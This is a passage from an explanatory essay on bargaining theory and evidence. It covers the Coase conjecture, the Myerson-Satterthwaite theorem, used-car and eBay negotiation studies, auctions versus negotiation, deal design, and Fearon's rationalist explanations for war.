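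She also has to use her guess cautiously. Suppose she puts his value at 0.7 but could be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction. If she asks for 0.7, she loses the sale half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If she asks for 0.6, she always sells and earns 0.6.

### The seller who can't stop cutting her price

The bottom right corner of the table may look too pessimistic, because an owner who doesn't know the buyer's value could still ask for 1/2 and see whether the buyer accepts.

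If he refuses to pay 1/2, she thinks his value is below 1/2 and cuts the price to 1/4, the best price for such a buyer. But a buyer with a value of 0.6 expects the price cut. He would gain 0.1 by paying 1/2 now, or 0.35 by paying 1/4 a round later, which is worth 0.315 today if his discount factor is 0.9. So he refuses as well, and her price of 1/2 sells to far fewer buyers than she hoped.

Ronald Coase raised this problem in 1972, using the example of the US government selling federal land. Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 12*, a set of MIT slides, that a seller who can't commit has to compete with her own future selves. The Coase conjecture is that as the time between offers shrinks, the opening price falls to the lowest value the buyer might have, which is zero here, and he accepts almost at once.

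Wolitzky gives a formula for this example when the seller makes all the offers. With a discount factor of 0.9, she opens at 0.24, and only buyers with values above 0.76 accept. She then cuts the price to 0.18, then to 0.14, and so on. She earns 0.12 on average, less than half of what a firm price would bring. With a discount factor of 0.99, she opens at 0.09 and earns about 0.045. Being able to make offers more quickly hurts her because she has more chances to give in to the temptation to cut the price.

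If the seller made offers quickly but cut her price slowly, only a few buyers would accept at each price. By skipping to the next price, she would lose a little money on those few but collect the rest of her profit sooner. Skipping is profitable as long as there is much profit left, so the price collapses.

The result should also hold when the buyer can make offers, if he can hide his value by making only offers she will refuse. He then gains a lot from secrecy, because he keeps nearly all of his value if she doesn't know it and can't commit, but would keep only half of it, or 1/4 on average, if she knew it.

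Coase's conclusion has exceptions. If the lowest possible value is zero, a patient seller may keep her price up because buyers expect that one hasty cut would make it collapse. She can then earn any average amount up to nearly 1/4. But it is hard to say when buyers would expect this.

Board and Pycia (2014) describe a stranger exception in *Outside Options and the Failure of the Coase Conjecture*. Suppose the buyer can leave for an alternative that is worth at least a little to him. Among the buyers who might wait for a lower price, consider the one with the lowest value. The seller will never charge less than that value, since everyone still waiting would pay it. That buyer therefore gains nothing by waiting and leaves now, and the same reasoning then applies to the buyer with the next lowest value. With nobody left waiting, the seller has no reason to cut her price. Board and Pycia find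 that she charges the monopoly price in every period, which she could not commit to if the buyer had no alternative.

This exception is fragile too. *Outside Options, Reputations, and the Partial Success of the Coase Conjecture* (2026) adds a small chance that either side is stubbornly committed to some price. As that chance approaches zero, the seller's price ends up below the lowest outside option or half the buyer's lowest possible value, whichever is larger. The buyer immediately accepts or leaves.

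### When both limits are secret

In most sales the buyer doesn't know the seller's limit either. Suppose the seller's value for the machine is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies a simple procedure in which each side writes down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two prices. Otherwise there is no deal.

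If both wrote down their true limits, they would trade whenever the buyer valued the machine more. But neither has any reason to be that honest. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found,

seller's price = 2/3 × her value + 1/4

buyer's price = 2/3 × his value + 1/12

An owner with a value of 0.4 asks for about 0.52. If she asked for 0.4, she would sell 52.5 percent of the time, with an average gain of 0.0875 per sale. Asking for 0.52 reduces her chance of selling to 35 percent but doubles the average gain per sale, so her expected gain rises by a third. A buyer with a value of 0.6 likewise bids less than his value, at 0.48. His bid is below her asking price, so they don't trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited both.

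With these prices, the two trade only if his value exceeds hers by at least 1/4.

### Why no other procedure does better

Better rules, such as several rounds of offers or a mediator, cannot fully solve this problem. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that if the two ranges of possible values overlap, no procedure that both sides join willingly and nobody subsidizes will lead to a deal every time the buyer values the good more than the seller does.

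The proof covers every bargaining procedure at once by using a shortcut called the revelation principle. Any bargaining game in which both sides are playing as well as they can could be replaced by a mediator who privately asks each side for its limit and then plays for each side as someone with that limit would have played. If the owner could gain by lying to the mediator, she could have gained in the original game by playing as if her limit were different, so she wasn't playing as well as she could. It is therefore enough to study mediators to whom both sides tell the truth.

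Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, give a version of the proof that shows why truth is too expensive:

1. Suppose the mediator wants honest answers and also wants every worthwhile sale to go through. One way to get both is to pay the seller the buyer's stated value and charge the buyer the seller's stated value. Neither side's answer then affects its own price, so neither gains by lying.
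2. If their values are 0.4 and 0.6, the seller receives 0.6 and the buyer pays 0.4. Each gains 0.2, but the sale created only 0.2 in total, so the mediator has to find the other 0.2.
3. The mediator can't recover the money through entry fees. A seller with a value of 1 expects to gain nothing and would refuse to pay, and so would a buyer with a value of 0.
4. Any other rules that achieve honesty and all worthwhile sales give each side the same expected gain, apart from a fixed fee or bonus. They therefore run into the same shortage.

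In the example, the mediator would need an average subsidy of 1/6 per pair, equal to the average gain from trade. Without a subsidy, some worthwhile deals have to fail.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out that the best any unsubsidized procedure could do in this example is to trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed prices already achieve this, capturing 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84 percent. Seven out of every 16 pairs who could gain from a deal don't get one, but they account for only about 16 percent of the possible gains because they are the pairs with the least to gain.

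Better negotiators can't remove this loss if both limits stay private. Exaggerating is the best thing each side can do, so training wouldn't correct it, and a more skilled negotiator would be at least as aware of this. The theorem covers any strategy the two might use against each other, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Skill can save the failed deals only by making a limit less private, for instance if the seller reads the buyer correctly or proves what her own alternative is worth.

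Talking for longer doesn't solve the problem either. In the sealed-price game, there is a 7/32 chance that the two prices reveal a gain of less than 1/4, and the rules then require both sides to walk away from a deal they know would benefit them. Real people would probably keep talking, but if they expected to, they would have less reason to write down reasonable prices. Ausubel and colleagues show that when both sides discount the future at the same rate, the theorem also applies to talks that unfold over time. Some deals that would have failed are instead delayed, which lowers their value.

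The theorem depends on its assumptions. If everyone knows that the owner's limit is below 70 and the buyer's is above 75, they can always trade at 72, however uncertain the exact limits are. The values also have to be spread over a continuous range. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile deal. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that fully efficient trade becomes possible if people are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth affects their choices enough. The loss also shrinks quickly as the number of buyers and sellers grows, roughly as one over the square of that number.

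People may also be more honest than the theory assumes. In laboratory experiments by Kathleen Valley and colleagues, pairs who could communicate did better than the theoretical maximum.

### Used cars

Until recently nobody had measured how much real bargainers lose in this way. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, measured this loss using about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at six American wholesale auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were car dealers, and the sellers were other dealers or large vehicle owners such as banks and rental companies.

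Each seller sets a secret minimum price before the auction. If the highest bid falls short of it, the auction house phones the seller, who can accept the bid, refuse it or name a higher price. Staff then phone the buyer, and the calls continue to alternate, usually two or three hours apart. The bids help to show what buyers would pay. The sellers' responses only put limits on what sellers would accept, so the estimates are ranges.

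For cars sold by dealers, perfect bargaining would have produced an average gain of between $2,442 and $5,045 per negotiation. Actual bargaining fell short by $422 to $1,139, or 17 to 23 percent of the possible gain. For cars sold by the large owners, the shortfall was 12 to 20 percent. More than a third of negotiations over dealers' cars failed, and in roughly half of those failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did.

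These losses are similar to the 16 percent in the theoretical example, but they have a different cause. Larsen calculates that the best possible procedure would have lost only $9 to $59 per dealer's car, because most buyers valued the car well above the seller's limit. Private information alone therefore explains little of the waste. The rest may come from poor rules for the phone calls, or from bad habits that each side has reason to keep up as long as the other does. The ideal procedure may also be too complicated to use, since everyone involved would need to know the full range of values that buyers and sellers might have.

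In the records, about 60 percent of failed negotiations over dealers' cars ended when the seller, or an auctioneer acting for the seller, refused the high bid without naming another price. In about another third, the seller named a price and the buyer walked away. Very few failed after a real exchange of offers. Some of these buyers and sellers were surely right to give up, given the time between calls and the number of other cars for sale, but one more offer may well have saved some of the deals.

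The loss would have been much larger without the auctions. Larsen estimates that 39 to 45 percent of the possible gain would have been lost if a seller had bargained with a randomly chosen buyer instead of the highest bidder.

### Haggling on eBay

Ordinary consumers seem to reach agreement less reliably than car dealers. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) studied eBay listings that invite buyers to offer less than the posted price. Among negotiations in which the buyer valued the item more than the seller did, at least 37 percent failed for the median product. The comparable figure for dealers' cars is about 21 to 26 percent.

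The eBay data cover 12,012 negotiations over 36 products, nearly all of them used. For one popular phone, buyers and sellers agreed in 28 percent of negotiations but should have agreed in at least 51 percent. The minimum rate of needless failure ranged from 18 to 54 percent across products.

These figures count failed deals, not lost money, so we can't compare them with the 12 to 23 percent for cars. They also don't prove that eBay users could have done better. In the theoretical example, even the best procedure fails to produce a deal for 44 percent of the pairs who could gain from one. A buyer who fails to get one phone can also try to buy another.

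Freyberger and Larsen found that failures were more common when the seller had more reviews or the buyer had more experience on eBay, so experience doesn't seem to prevent them. Perhaps experienced people hold out for better terms, which could benefit them on average even if some deals are lost. Failures were less common for new products and when sellers had set eBay to accept or decline certain offers automatically. Sending messages and posting more photos were also associated with fewer failures, but those differences could be due to chance.

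### What better play could recover

The used-car estimates are the best guide to how much of the loss could be recovered, because they separate out the part that is unavoidable. In principle, a better way of bargaining could add between $377 and $1,123 in value to the average negotiation over a dealer's car. If the two sides shared that equally, each would gain about $190 to $560, which is a lot on cars that typically sold for six or seven thousand dollars. However, no single negotiator could capture this gain just by bargaining better, because the avoidable loss depends partly on how the other side behaves and perhaps partly on the rules.

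The right to make a final offer would be worth more to a buyer than knowing the seller's limit. Larsen estimates that buyers of cars sold by dealers gained about $830 per negotiation, and would have gained at least $1,416 if they could have made one take-it-or-leave-it offer, even without learning anything new about the sellers. Some of the increase comes from no longer having to pay at least the auction price. Sellers' gains would have fallen from at least $1,171 to about $365, and many more deals might have failed.

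Larsen and Zhang (2022), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, turn this comparison into a measure of bargaining power. A side scores 0 percent if it does only as well as it would if the other side made a final offer, and 100 percent if it does as well as it would if it made the final offer itself. In the example where both values are secret, the seller expects to gain 1/12 if she makes the final offer, 1/24 if the buyer does, and 9/128 with sealed prices. With sealed prices, she and the buyer therefore each score 69 percent. The scores can add up to more than 100 percent because a final offer from either side wastes a quarter of the possible gains, while sealed prices waste only 16 percent.

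Across about 131,000 attempts by large owners to sell cars, Larsen and Zhang put the buyers' score at 64 percent and the sellers' at 62 percent, so neither side had much of an edge. But when the seller was a car manufacturer, it scored over 90 percent and the buyers only 4. At least part of the difference arises because many more dealers compete for manufacturers' cars, so the scores don't show that manufacturers employ brilliant negotiators.

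Someone who knows the other side's limit can score above 100 percent, because 100 percent is the score for someone who makes the final offer but has to guess that limit. In the example with two secret values, a seller who made the final offer and knew the buyer's limit would gain 1/6 on average, twice what she would gain by guessing.

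## Is it worth more to bargain better or to change who is at the table?

A seller has only one buyer for the machine and knows only that his value for it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If she names the best firm price, she earns 1/4 on average. *Auctions Versus Negotiations* (Bulow and Klemperer, 1996) compares this with having a second buyer of the same kind but no bargaining ability. In the paper's auction, the price rises until one of the two buyers drops out, and the seller has to accept that price, however low.

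With two buyers, the price is the lower of their values, which averages 1/3. The second buyer is therefore worth more to the seller than the ability to choose the best price and stick to it.

Bulow and Klemperer prove that, under certain conditions, a simple auction with one extra buyer earns the seller more on average than any way of negotiating without that buyer, however many buyers there are to begin with. They conclude that negotiating skill is worth little compared with more competition.

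The table shows the seller's average earnings, in thousands of dollars, if the machine is of no use to her and worth up to 100 to each buyer. The best possible method in this example is an auction with a firm minimum price of 50.

| Number of buyers | Simple auction | Best possible method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| 3 | 50.0 | 53.1 |
| 4 | 60.0 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 66.7 | 67.2 |

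With five buyers, switching from a simple auction to the best method adds only about $500, while a sixth buyer would add about $4,800.

### Why the extra buyer wins

The proof uses marginal revenue, an idea from the theory of monopoly. If the seller cuts her firm price slightly, she sells to some buyers who wouldn't have paid the old price, but she earns less from everyone who would have. In the example with values from 0 to 1, the net gain from selling to a buyer with value v, which is that buyer's marginal revenue, is 2v − 1. This is 0.6 for a buyer with a value of 0.8 and −0.4 for one with a value of 0.3.

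1. On average, the seller earns the marginal revenue of whoever gets the machine, or zero if she keeps it.
2. With one buyer, the best she can do is sell only when his marginal revenue is positive. She therefore earns the larger of his marginal revenue and zero, which is 1/4 on average.
3. In an auction with two buyers, the one with the higher value wins, and he also has the higher marginal revenue. She earns the larger of the two marginal revenues.
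4. The second buyer's marginal revenue is zero on average, because a seller who charged nothing would sell to everyone and earn nothing.

Adding the second buyer replaces a certain zero with a gamble that averages zero. The seller gets whichever is worth more to her, the gamble or the first buyer, so the gamble can only help her on average.

She won't do better every time. In a quarter of cases, the first buyer's value is above 1/2 and the second's is below it, and she would have earned more by asking the first buyer for 1/2.

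### What counts as an extra buyer

The theorem requires serious buyers, who each value the machine at least as much as the seller does. In the example, adding a second buyer earns the seller as much as the best firm price only if that buyer has at least a 75 percent chance of being serious. The buyers must also be alike. If the second were a dealer whose value was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1/2, the auction would earn only 0.21, less than the 0.25 the seller could get from the first buyer alone.

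Bulow and Klemperer also leave out the time and money it takes to find buyers. If each buyer cost $5,000 to find, the seller in the example above should stop at five. Holding an auction doesn't guarantee a good result either. Klemperer (2002) writes in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* that many auctions have worked very badly, including some that leading academic economists helped to design.

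The comparison is generous to negotiation in one respect, because it assumes the negotiating seller can make binding commitments. Real sellers often can't commit, and a seller who keeps cutting her price may earn far less than 1/4.

But the theorem allows for less skill than its conclusion suggests, because its ideal negotiator knows only the range of values the buyer might have. If she could read his value perfectly and make one final offer, she would earn 1/2, as much as in a simple auction with three buyers. Even if she could only place his value in the right quarter of the range, she would earn 0.39, more than the 0.33 from an auction with two buyers. If she read his value perfectly but could not make a final offer, however, and split that value evenly with him, she would be back at 1/4.

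### Selling a company

In 1993, Paramount agreed to sell itself to Viacom, knowing that QVC was also interested in bidding. The agreement gave Viacom options on 24 million Paramount shares and a $100 million fee if anyone else bought Paramount. The boards argued that Paramount had obtained a higher price by shutting out other bidders. QVC challenged the deal and won in the Delaware courts. Bulow and Klemperer support that decision, since on their theory a seller shouldn't give up an auction even for a high offer.

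If they are right, one might expect companies to sell for much more in auctions. Takeover buyers since 1990 have paid substantial premiums despite few rival public bids, which CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Inside the Black Box of Private Merger Negotiations* (2019) describes as a puzzle. Boone and Mulherin (2007), in *How Are Firms Sold?*, found that much of the competition happens in private. About half of the companies they studied from the 1990s held an auction among several bidders before any public announcement, while the rest negotiated with a single bidder. However, the sellers' shareholders gained about as much either way.

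This doesn't refute the theorem, because companies choose how to sell themselves. A company with one obvious buyer may negotiate, and one with several plausible buyers may hold an auction, so the two groups differ in more than the method of sale. A single bidder may also pay well to keep rivals from entering, in which case there is competition even though only one buyer is at the table.

Gentry and Stroup (2019), in *Entry Competition in Takeover Auctions*, tried to separate these effects with a model based on records of who took part in each sale. They also found that auctions and negotiations produced similar prices on average, but the better method differed between companies. Auctions tended to do better when buyers were unsure what the company was worth before inspecting it, as in consumer products and finance, while negotiations tended to do better when the value was clearer, as in oil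 and chemicals. More than half of the potential bidders invited to an auction declined, so a long list of invitations can produce little competition.

Among companies that invite at least two bidders, inviting more isn't associated with better results. *Bidder Pools in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Carlin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 604 takeovers of such companies from 2005 to 2019. Companies that contacted seven bidders or fewer earned returns about 7 percentage points higher than those that contacted more. The mergers with fewer bidders didn't create measurably more total value, and the buyers' returns were lower, so the sellers seem to have got a larger share.

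Carlin and colleagues think this is because some companies have very similar potential buyers, and two similar buyers compete harder than two different ones. If both buyers in the earlier example always had the same value, the auction price would equal that value, and the seller would earn 1/2 on average instead of 1/3. She would then have little reason to pay for a third bidder. Potential buyers' share prices moved together more closely when the seller contacted fewer of them, which fits this explanation. But Carlin and colleagues say they haven't shown that inviting fewer bidders causes higher returns.

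The form of payment may matter too. They credit Hoffmann and Vladimirov (2025) with a theory in which negotiation can beat an auction when the buyer pays in shares, because the seller can offer a menu of contracts that reveals what each buyer expects from the merger. In the takeovers they studied, sellers did contact more bidders in cash deals than in stock deals. None of this evidence gives a direct estimate of what one more bidder is worth to a company, and that value probably varies a great deal.

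### When sellers join forces

Competition can also work against the owner. Suppose a second owner has an identical machine, also worth 60 to its owner, and the buyer, whose limit is 100, needs only one. If the first owner asks for 80, the second can ask for 79, and the first can then drop to 78. Neither has a reason to stop until the price reaches 60. The buyer won't pay the first owner more than the second would charge, so the ZOPA shrinks to a single price, and the first owner gains nothing from negotiating skill.

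Now suppose the owners agree to sell only one machine, through one representative, and to share the profit. The buyer can't buy elsewhere, so the ZOPA is again 60 to 100. With equal bargaining weights, the price is 80 and each owner gains 10. Skill also matters again, since raising the representative's weight to 0.75 would raise the price to 90.

The agreement is hard to keep. If one owner secretly offered the buyer a machine for 75, that owner would gain 15 instead of 10, and the buyer would save 5. Unless the owners can bind themselves to the agreement, or expect to deal with each other again, each has good reason to cheat. Competition law also forbids many such agreements between firms, though workers can often bargain together legally through a union.

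Bulow and Klemperer extend their theorem to show that an industry would earn more by competing for enough extra customers than by colluding perfectly over its existing ones. Suppose two owners have no use for their machines, and each of two buyers wants one and is equally likely to value it at any amount between 0 and 1. If the owners collude, their best price is 1/2 per machine, which earns them 1/2 between them on average. If they find two more buyers and compete, the machines sell for an average of 2/5 each, so they earn 4/5. With only one more buyer, they would earn 1/2, the same as from perfect collusion.

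### Moves before the talks

In *3-D Negotiation*, Lax and Sebenius (2003) divide negotiation into tactics at the table, the design of the deal, and the setup, which includes who takes part, in what order, over which issues and by when. They argue that many negotiators concentrate on the first two and neglect the third. Lax and Sebenius (2007) write that a good setup combined with the right tactics can achieve results that tactics alone could not.

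Choosing the parties is the most familiar of these moves. In *When Auctions Met Negotiations*, Lax describes a seller who tells every potential buyer that there are others, so each must improve its offer to win. Although no one has announced an auction, the negotiation starts to resemble one.

The order of talks can matter even when everybody is equally skilled. Suppose a developer needs two neighboring plots. Together they are worth 100 to him, but neither is worth anything alone, to him or its current owner. He buys the first plot and then bargains for the second. He can't recover what he paid for the first, so he and the second owner split the full 100, and she gets 50. The first owner can foresee that the developer will gain only 50 from the later deal, so she and the developer split that amount and each end up with 25.

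The two owners get 75 between them by selling separately. If they bargained as a single party, they would get 50 in total and the developer would keep 50, twice what he gets when they sell separately. He would gain by persuading them to appoint a joint representative, and they should refuse. Joining forces helps sellers whose goods can replace each other, but it can hurt sellers whose goods are useful only in combination.

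Deadlines can be just as powerful. When the machine's owner and the buyer take turns making offers, moving the deadline from round two to round three can raise the owner's gain from 4 to 36.4, because she then makes the last offer. This works only if she makes the deadline final and the buyer believes that it is.

Most of these moves change the parties' alternatives, patience or commitments, so they are not negotiating skill as defined here, though they still take judgment. Sebenius warns in *3-D Negotiation Strategy* that good negotiating skills may be of little help at the wrong table. The case for this approach comes from an analysis of hundreds of negotiations and from practical experience, not from controlled comparisons, so it is hard to estimate how much a typical negotiator would gain.

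### Trading one issue for another

A negotiator can also gain by changing the deal instead of the parties. Suppose an American firm and a European firm have developed a drug together and must divide the rights to sell it. The American firm values the American market at 80 and the European market at 20. The European firm values the American market at 20 and the European market at 80.

If the firms share each market equally, each gets 40 + 10 = 50. If each takes its home market, each gets 80. To reach 80 by bargaining harder over shares of both markets, one firm would have to win 80 percent of each, leaving the other with 20. Trading markets gives it the same 80 and also raises the other firm from 50 to 80.

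De Dreu (2014) recommends adding issues, exchanging honest information about priorities, and making offers that cover several issues at once. If the two firms settled the American market before the European one, they could easily agree on an equal split both times and never notice the better deal.

A firm takes some risk by being honest about its priorities. Once the American firm reveals how much it wants its home market, the European firm could pretend to want that market just as much. It might demand all of Europe plus a quarter of America, which would give it 85 and leave the American firm with 60. That is still more than the 50 the American firm would get without the trade, so a firm can benefit from finding a trade even if it gets the smaller share of the gain.

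### How often do people miss joint gains?

Some joint gains don't require the parties to trade concessions. The machine's owner might want to deliver early because she needs the floor space, and the buyer might want it early because he has orders to fill. If each assumes the other prefers a later date, they may compromise on a date later than either wants.

*Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found that people often didn't realize they wanted the same thing, and sometimes settled for a worse outcome even when they did realize it. Agreeing on something both sides want should be easier than finding a trade, because neither side has to give anything up.

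The mistakes seem to have more than one cause. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, distinguish two errors. Negotiators may assume that the other side has the same priorities, which hides possible trades, or they may fail to notice that both sides want the same outcome on an issue. The two errors appeared to be unrelated, so someone who is good at spotting trades may still overlook a shared interest. Negotiators who learned about the other side's interests early earned more than those who learned later.

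Thompson (2000), in *The Mind and Heart of the Negotiator*, goes further and writes that virtually all negotiators fail to reach the win-win agreements they want, usually without knowing it. That is a sweeping claim for a textbook. Experimenters can detect these failures most easily because they assign the values themselves. In an ordinary business deal, nobody has a record of what both sides would have accepted.

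Bringing a colleague can help. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that when at least one side was a team, the two sides exchanged more information, found more trades and earned more in total. Both teams and individuals believed that a team would have an advantage over a single opponent, but the results didn't bear this out. The extra person made the deal better without winning the team a larger share of it. (Intelligence also seems to help people find joint gains.)

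### Improving a deal after signing

People who miss joint gains because they are afraid to reveal their priorities might find it easier to look for improvements once they have a deal. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, proposed this in 1985 under the name "post-settlement settlement". The two sides sign the best agreement they can reach, then let a third party look for one that both would prefer. If either side rejects the new proposal, the first agreement stands.

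The two drug firms could sign a contract to share both markets equally, worth 50 to each. A mediator could then ask each firm privately about its priorities and suggest that each take its home market. The signed contract would be each firm's BATNA, so neither would risk getting less than 50 by considering the suggestion, and together they could gain another 60.

Raiffa's proposal doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate. A firm that expects a second round has more reason to bargain hard in the first, because the first contract sets the starting point for the second. It may also mislead the mediator about its priorities to get a larger share of the improvement. But the mediator only has to find a deal that both firms prefer to the first contract, not the best possible deal, and each firm can always keep that contract.

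### What limits these gains

If the owner, the buyer and the terms stay the same, bargaining skill cannot raise the price of the machine above 100. Finding a buyer who would pay 150 removes that limit, and so does adding installation to the deal. Knowing how to change the situation can therefore be worth more than the entire original surplus.

The new limit depends first on which other buyers exist and what they would pay. If nobody would pay more than 100 for the machine, no search can raise the price above 100. If the next-highest bidder would pay only 65, competition alone won't push the price much above 65.

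What people want also limits how much a deal can be worth to them in total. The drug firms can raise their total from 100 to 160 because they want different markets, and no division of those two markets would be worth more than 160. If both valued America at 80 and Europe at 20, every division would be worth 100 in total, and they could only argue about the shares.

Finally, the principal, the person or firm with the stake in the deal, has to be able to carry out the plan. The owner can't sell installation without a crew, and she can't set a late deadline if she needs the money this week. Even if the American firm sees that it should give up Europe, it can't do so if it has already promised the European rights to somebody else.

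## How much can diplomacy shift when war is the alternative?

Two countries, A and B, both claim a stretch of land. If they can't agree how to divide it, they can fight, and the winner will take all of it. A would win with probability 0.7. The war would cost each side a tenth of the land's value.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as a bargaining problem in which war is an outside option. A can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 of the land's value from fighting, so it will refuse any smaller share. B can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it will let A have up to 0.8. Both prefer any division that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 to a war. In general, the range runs from

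A's chance of winning − A's cost of war

to

A's chance of winning + B's cost of war

The width of the bargaining range is the sum of the two sides' costs of war, here 0.2, and diplomacy can't move the outcome by more than that unless it changes the odds or the costs. If two equally good diplomats would settle at 0.7, a brilliant one could get A at most 0.1 more. A would gain just as much from an ally who raised its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.8, because the whole range would move up by 0.1.

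Diplomacy can shift the outcome more when war is more destructive. If war cost each side 0.3, A would accept as little as 0.4, and B would give up almost everything to avoid fighting. Fearon measures these costs relative to the stakes, so the range of deals both sides prefer to war is also wide when neither side cares much about the land.

The outcome within the range depends partly on who already holds the land. If A has 0.65 of it, neither side can credibly threaten war to get more. If A has only half, it would rather fight than accept that. Under the outside option principle, B need only raise A's share to 0.6 to prevent war. But in Fearon's simplest model, A can seize as much as it likes, and B must then accept the loss or fight. A takes 0.8, gaining the extra 0.2 by moving first, without having to persuade B.

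### Why countries fight anyway

War destroys resources that the two sides could have shared. Even a country that gains more from a war than it loses would have done better to get the same terms without fighting. Fearon therefore thinks an explanation of war has to show why the two sides didn't find a deal that both preferred. He doesn't think it is enough to say that no world government prevents wars, or that both sides expected to gain.

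The puzzle assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their countries. Fearon thinks few have, with Hitler as a possible exception.

One common explanation is that both sides are too optimistic. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 and B puts its own at 0.6. A insists on at least 0.6 of the land, but B will give up no more than 0.5. The bargaining range disappears whenever the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 plus the total cost of war.

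Rational leaders should realize that the other side may know something they don't, and both sides could gain by sharing information, but Fearon argues that they often have too much to lose by doing so. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this too, they might have made the concessions that Japan wanted. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had revealed its plan for winning, the plan might have stopped working.

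### Gambling on the other side's limit

Countries can also fight when they agree about the odds. In the first dispute, suppose instead that B's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.3, and only B knows it. B will always accept a demand of 0.7. If A demands 0.8, B will fight if its cost is below 0.1, which happens a third of the time.

A then gets 0.8 two thirds of the time and 0.6 otherwise, for an average of 0.733. No other single demand does better. A perfectly rational government would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of war for an average gain of 0.033.

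Asking B how much a war would cost B doesn't help A, because B would claim that the cost was low whether or not it was. Fearon proves that unless A chooses its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war stays the same.

He finds the same problem in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor was hiding how strongly he supported Austria because he didn't want Germany to look like the aggressor, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. As a result, Britain's foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was much harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

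Good advice could help a great deal with this kind of ignorance. Suppose an adviser can tell A only whether B's cost is above or below 0.15. A should demand 0.85 if it is above, which B will always accept, and 0.725 if it is below. The overall risk of war then falls from one in three to one in twelve, and A's average result rises from 0.733 to 0.777. B loses only about 0.003 on average, so nearly all of A's gain comes from avoiding wars.

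However, the adviser would need evidence that B couldn't easily fake. If B knew that A was judging B's costs from its speeches, B would make fiercer speeches.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

In another dispute, the land yields an income of 1 a year, and both countries discount the future so that holding it forever is worth 10. B would have a 0.7 chance of winning a war this year, but only a 0.3 chance from next year, because A is growing stronger. A war would cost each side 1.

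If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If it waits, A will leave B only what B could get by fighting next year, which is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2, or 1.8 in today's terms. Even if A hands over all of this year's income, which is 1, B gets only 2.8 by keeping the peace.

Both would be better off if B received 70 percent of the income for ever. That would be worth 7 to B and 3 to A, while A can expect only 2 from a war this year. But A can't commit to keep paying once it is stronger, so B attacks, even though neither side has misjudged the other. In Fearon's account, the peace B would have to accept is bad enough to make it attack, even if it doesn't fear being attacked later.

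German leaders had a similar worry about Russia's growing army in 1914. Fearon doubts that this worry caused the war by itself, because German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would stay out. But it made them more willing to take the risk.

Land can create the same problem if it has military value. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they thought he would use the islands to press for more, and this led to a war that Fearon says both sides clearly wished to avoid.

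A large advantage in striking first can also rule out peace. In the original dispute, suppose A would win with a probability of 0.85 if it attacked first and 0.55 if B did. A will hold back only if it has at least 0.75 of the land, and B only if A has no more than 0.65, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that the advantage is ever this large in practice, and finds no sign that leaders thought it was this large, even in 1914. A smaller advantage still narrows the range of divisions both sides would accept. If A's chances were 0.75 and 0.65, the range would be half as wide as in the original dispute.

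Better persuasion can't solve these problems, because the other side is right not to trust the promise. An adviser might still find a way to make the promise unnecessary. A rising country can give up some sources of its new strength, or let its rival make matching gains, as European powers sometimes did when one of them won territory. This can be in the rising country's interest if it prevents an attack, though its leaders may struggle to explain that at home.

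### Things that are hard to divide

Fearon's third explanation for war is that the two sides can't divide what they are fighting over. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one person could hold.

Fearon finds indivisible issues a less convincing explanation for war than the other two, because countries can pay each other or trade one issue for another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. In principle, two princes claiming the same throne could even take turns ruling. Fearon thinks the obstacle is usually political, since no court or public would have accepted alternating kings. A good negotiator can help by suggesting a payment or trade that nobody has considered, but a leader whose voters regard the disputed land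 as sacred may still be unable to accept it.

Other scholars have questioned whether this account is complete. Slantchev (2005), in *Causes of War*, adds the costs of peace to the list. If deterring each other cost A and B more than the 0.2 that a war would cost, they might gain nothing by staying at peace. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. If so, an excellent adviser could lower the risk of war but still couldn't predict which crises would end in one.

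### Stakes, strength and resolve

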